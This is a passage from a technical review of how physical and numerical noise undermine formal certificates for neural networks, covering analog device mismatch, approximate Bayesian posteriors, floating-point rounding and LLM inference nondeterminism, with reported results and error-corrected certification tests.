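### Enclosing device mismatch

Transistors with the same design differ slightly after manufacture, a variation called device mismatch. Engineers usually test an analog circuit for mismatch with Monte Carlo simulation, using random deviations in every run. In 2025, Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues replaced most of this simulation with bound propagation in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*.

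Their circuit uses 130-nanometre technology and represents numbers as currents, with 50 nanoamperes standing for the value 1. Currents add up where wires meet. A current mirror, a circuit that copies a current, passes only positive sums and so acts as a ReLU. It then scales the result by a 6-bit weight. To model mismatch, they multiply each neuron's weighted sum by

1 + αε in the first layer, and 1 + βε in later layers

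where ε can be any number between −1 and 1, separately for each neuron. The first layer needs more transistors and has larger errors, so α is greater than β. The user chooses how much of the variation to cover, for example one or three standard deviations, and a simulation of two connected neurons then supplies α and β. It takes 75 seconds, and the values can be reused for other ReLU networks with the same circuit.

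Zonotopes and affine arithmetic decision diagrams are two ways of enclosing all possible outputs. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding between −1 and 1 times each direction in a list. It keeps linear relations between neurons but has to approximate a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. An affine arithmetic decision diagram splits the set where that input is zero and follows both parts separately. This gives a tighter enclosure, but the number of parts can double at every neuron. Both methods overestimate the effect of multiplying an uncertain signal by an uncertain factor.

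The flower classifier (Iris) had 8 hidden neurons, and the digit classifier had 10 and used images of 14 × 14 pixels.

| | Flowers | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 75 | 100 |
| Correct without mismatch | 69 | 87 |
| Proved correct with zonotopes | 59 | 74 |
| Proved correct with decision diagrams | 63 | similar to zonotopes |
| Time for Monte Carlo simulation | 2.2 hours | 45 hours |
| Time with zonotopes | 0.27 seconds | 0.76 seconds |
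| Time with decision diagrams | 0.18 seconds | 0.44 seconds |

The enclosures are valid however the neurons are correlated. If the limits are at three standard deviations, a Gaussian factor leaves its interval with probability 0.27%. The digit network has 20 such factors, so all of them stay within their intervals on at least 94.6% of chips, whatever their correlations. On those chips, every digit proved correct at these limits is classified correctly. At one standard deviation, the same argument gives no useful bound, and even independent factors would all stay within their intervals on only 0.05% of chips. It is unclear whether the counts in the table use one or three standard deviations, and at least one flower passed at one but not at three.

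At three standard deviations, the zonotopes contained 99.99% of the simulated outputs. But the data for the noise model also came from a circuit simulator, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model or the simulator describes finished chips. The model also leaves out temperature and ageing, and makes each error proportional to the neuron's total. If two connections contribute 100 and −98 nanoamperes, and mismatch changes each separately by up to 5%, the total of 2 nanoamperes could be off by 9.9, while a 5% error in the total is only 0.1. The simulations suggest that such cases were rare in these two networks, but larger networks have many more contributions that nearly cancel.

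### Larger networks on analog chips

The digit network in the Frankfurt-led study has about 2,000 weights, and analog hardware already runs much larger networks. In 2023, *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reported a speech model with 45 million weights on more than 140 million memory devices. Later, *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* described a language model with 7.1 million distinct weights on a single chip. Its average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the digital version's.

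Feng and colleagues tested models with 8 billion parameters on their cluster, running the linear layers of each transformer block on analog chips and the rest digitally. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Llama-3's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The accuracy of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, fell from 70.2% to 62.8% with 256 refinement steps. With 512 steps it fell only from 74.1% to 71.2%, but each answer took twice as long. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that unmodified language models on such hardware perform worse than digital models with 4-bit precision.

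Protecting the most sensitive part of the computation can reduce the effect of noise. In the 2026 study of analog token records, which simulated nine language models, noise raised average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from 11.06 to 33.91. Keeping the records of the first 8 and the latest 120 tokens in digital memory lowered it to 11.95. These figures are averages over benchmarks, whereas a certificate for one input would need limits on the noise in billions of weights, including its correlations.

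### When the posterior is only approximate

Certificates for Bayesian networks apply to an approximate posterior, which can differ greatly from the true one. A common approximation gives each weight an independent Gaussian, which discards correlations between weights.

Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with variance 1 each and correlation −0.9. The usual variational method fits independent Gaussians with variance 0.19. If the network is unsafe when the weights differ by more than 2, then 0.12% of draws from the approximation are unsafe, compared with 30% of draws from the true posterior.

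If the deployed system draws its weights from the approximate posterior, the certificate correctly describes its behaviour, however far the approximation is from the true posterior. The error matters when someone uses the certificate to judge what the data support, for example to prove that a network is suitably unsure about an unfamiliar image. The difference can be large, as Cardelli and colleagues showed in tests where estimated robustness changed with the approximation method. Even the exact posterior depends on the chosen prior and likelihood.

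Klein also describes a photonic processor that uses the natural fluctuations of chaotic light to make its random draws. A certificate for such a device depends both on how well the light reproduces the intended distribution and on how well that distribution approximates the posterior.

### Rounding in digital networks

Digital networks also deviate from their mathematical definition because computers round after almost every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that this rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

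Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied certificates that compare the top class's lead with the most it can change. If L limits how fast the lead over another class changes with the input, the decision is safe within distance r when

lead > L · r

This test has some slack because L is usually an overestimate, and that slack might absorb rounding errors. Murray searched for failures in three ordinary image classifiers with 32-bit arithmetic and found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, he found no test image with a false certificate.

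Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, and cancelled it in the output layer. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.3 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect, and the classifier's measured accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, he found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

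His remedy adds two terms to the test:

lead > L · r + E_centre + E_ball

E_centre is an upper bound on the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E_ball is an upper bound on that error at every input within distance r. The new test rejected all the false certificates. On MNIST, it reduced the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, but measuring the actual deviations with 64-bit arithmetic before deployment raised it to 27.52%. Each certificate takes milliseconds on a laptop.

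The method certified nothing with 16-bit arithmetic. Its theory also assumes standard rounding after every operation and does not cover specialised hardware routines. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the program that computes the certificates.

### One prompt, many answers

A language model at temperature zero always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. In a test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens" and 8 as "New York City".

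Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control how many other requests arrive with theirs.

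Small numerical differences can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points with a common 16-bit format and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

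For a certificate, batch size is a source of noise whose distribution depends on other people's behaviour. If someone tests a prompt a million times on an idle server, one request at a time, all the answers may be identical. The million runs then amount to a single observation and give no information about a busy server. An attacker might also influence the noise by sending extra requests.

Fixing the order of the additions can remove this noise. Thinking Machines Lab's version gave 1,000 identical answers, but in a speed test it took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for a later implementation.

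A fixed order of arithmetic operations on one type of GPU does not guarantee the same result on another. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, made the linear layers give identical bits on three generations of GPUs, but their method does not cover attention and some other operations. They also traced some variation to one model's prompt template, which inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs.

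Reproducible arithmetic still has rounding errors. A network that makes the same errors on every run can violate its certificate every time, so the certificate needs error terms like Murray's as well.

### What protection costs

One remedy is to certify the network for a whole set of noise distributions, as Berrada and colleagues did for pixel noise. This requires a larger safety margin. Suppose an output is unsafe when a single noise term with mean zero exceeds some threshold. The table shows how many standard deviations above zero the threshold must be.

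| Permitted noise | Failure at most 1% | Failure at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known standard deviation | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation up to 20% higher | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Any symmetric distribution with a single peak | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| Any distribution with the same mean and variance | 9.9 | 31.6 |

Allowing for a slightly wrong standard deviation weakens the guarantee much less than allowing for a noise distribution of unknown shape. If the certificate has to cover every joint distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the model, it has to add 0.1 to the failure probability, so it cannot give a bound below 10%.

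Testing the noise model on the device can justify a smaller set, but a passed test only rules out errors large enough for it to detect. It helps to directly measure the quantity the certificate depends on. In the example with 100 neurons, 200 readings of the average estimate its variance to within about 10%, which is enough to notice the doubling caused by correlations of 0.01. By contrast, measuring a single correlation to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 readings, and there are 4,950 pairs. However, a real network computes thousands of weighted sums, and testing one does not cover the others. The tests must also include enough chips and the full range of operating temperatures.

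Monitoring can detect changes in the noise after deployment, and it takes less effort to measure the noise than to wait for failures. If the standard deviation in the 100-neuron example rises by 20%, the failure probability increases about 50-fold, but only to 1.5 in 100,000, so an operator would probably see no failures in thousands of runs. About 500 readings of the noise would clearly reveal the rise. However, these readings take up device time, and the certificate may already be invalid before the monitor raises an alarm.

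An operator who detects drift can recalibrate the chip. In the ALBERT test, drift reduced accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration kept the drop below 1%. However, recalibration changes the errors in the network, so unless the existing certificate covers the recalibrated chip, the operator has to compute a new certificate.
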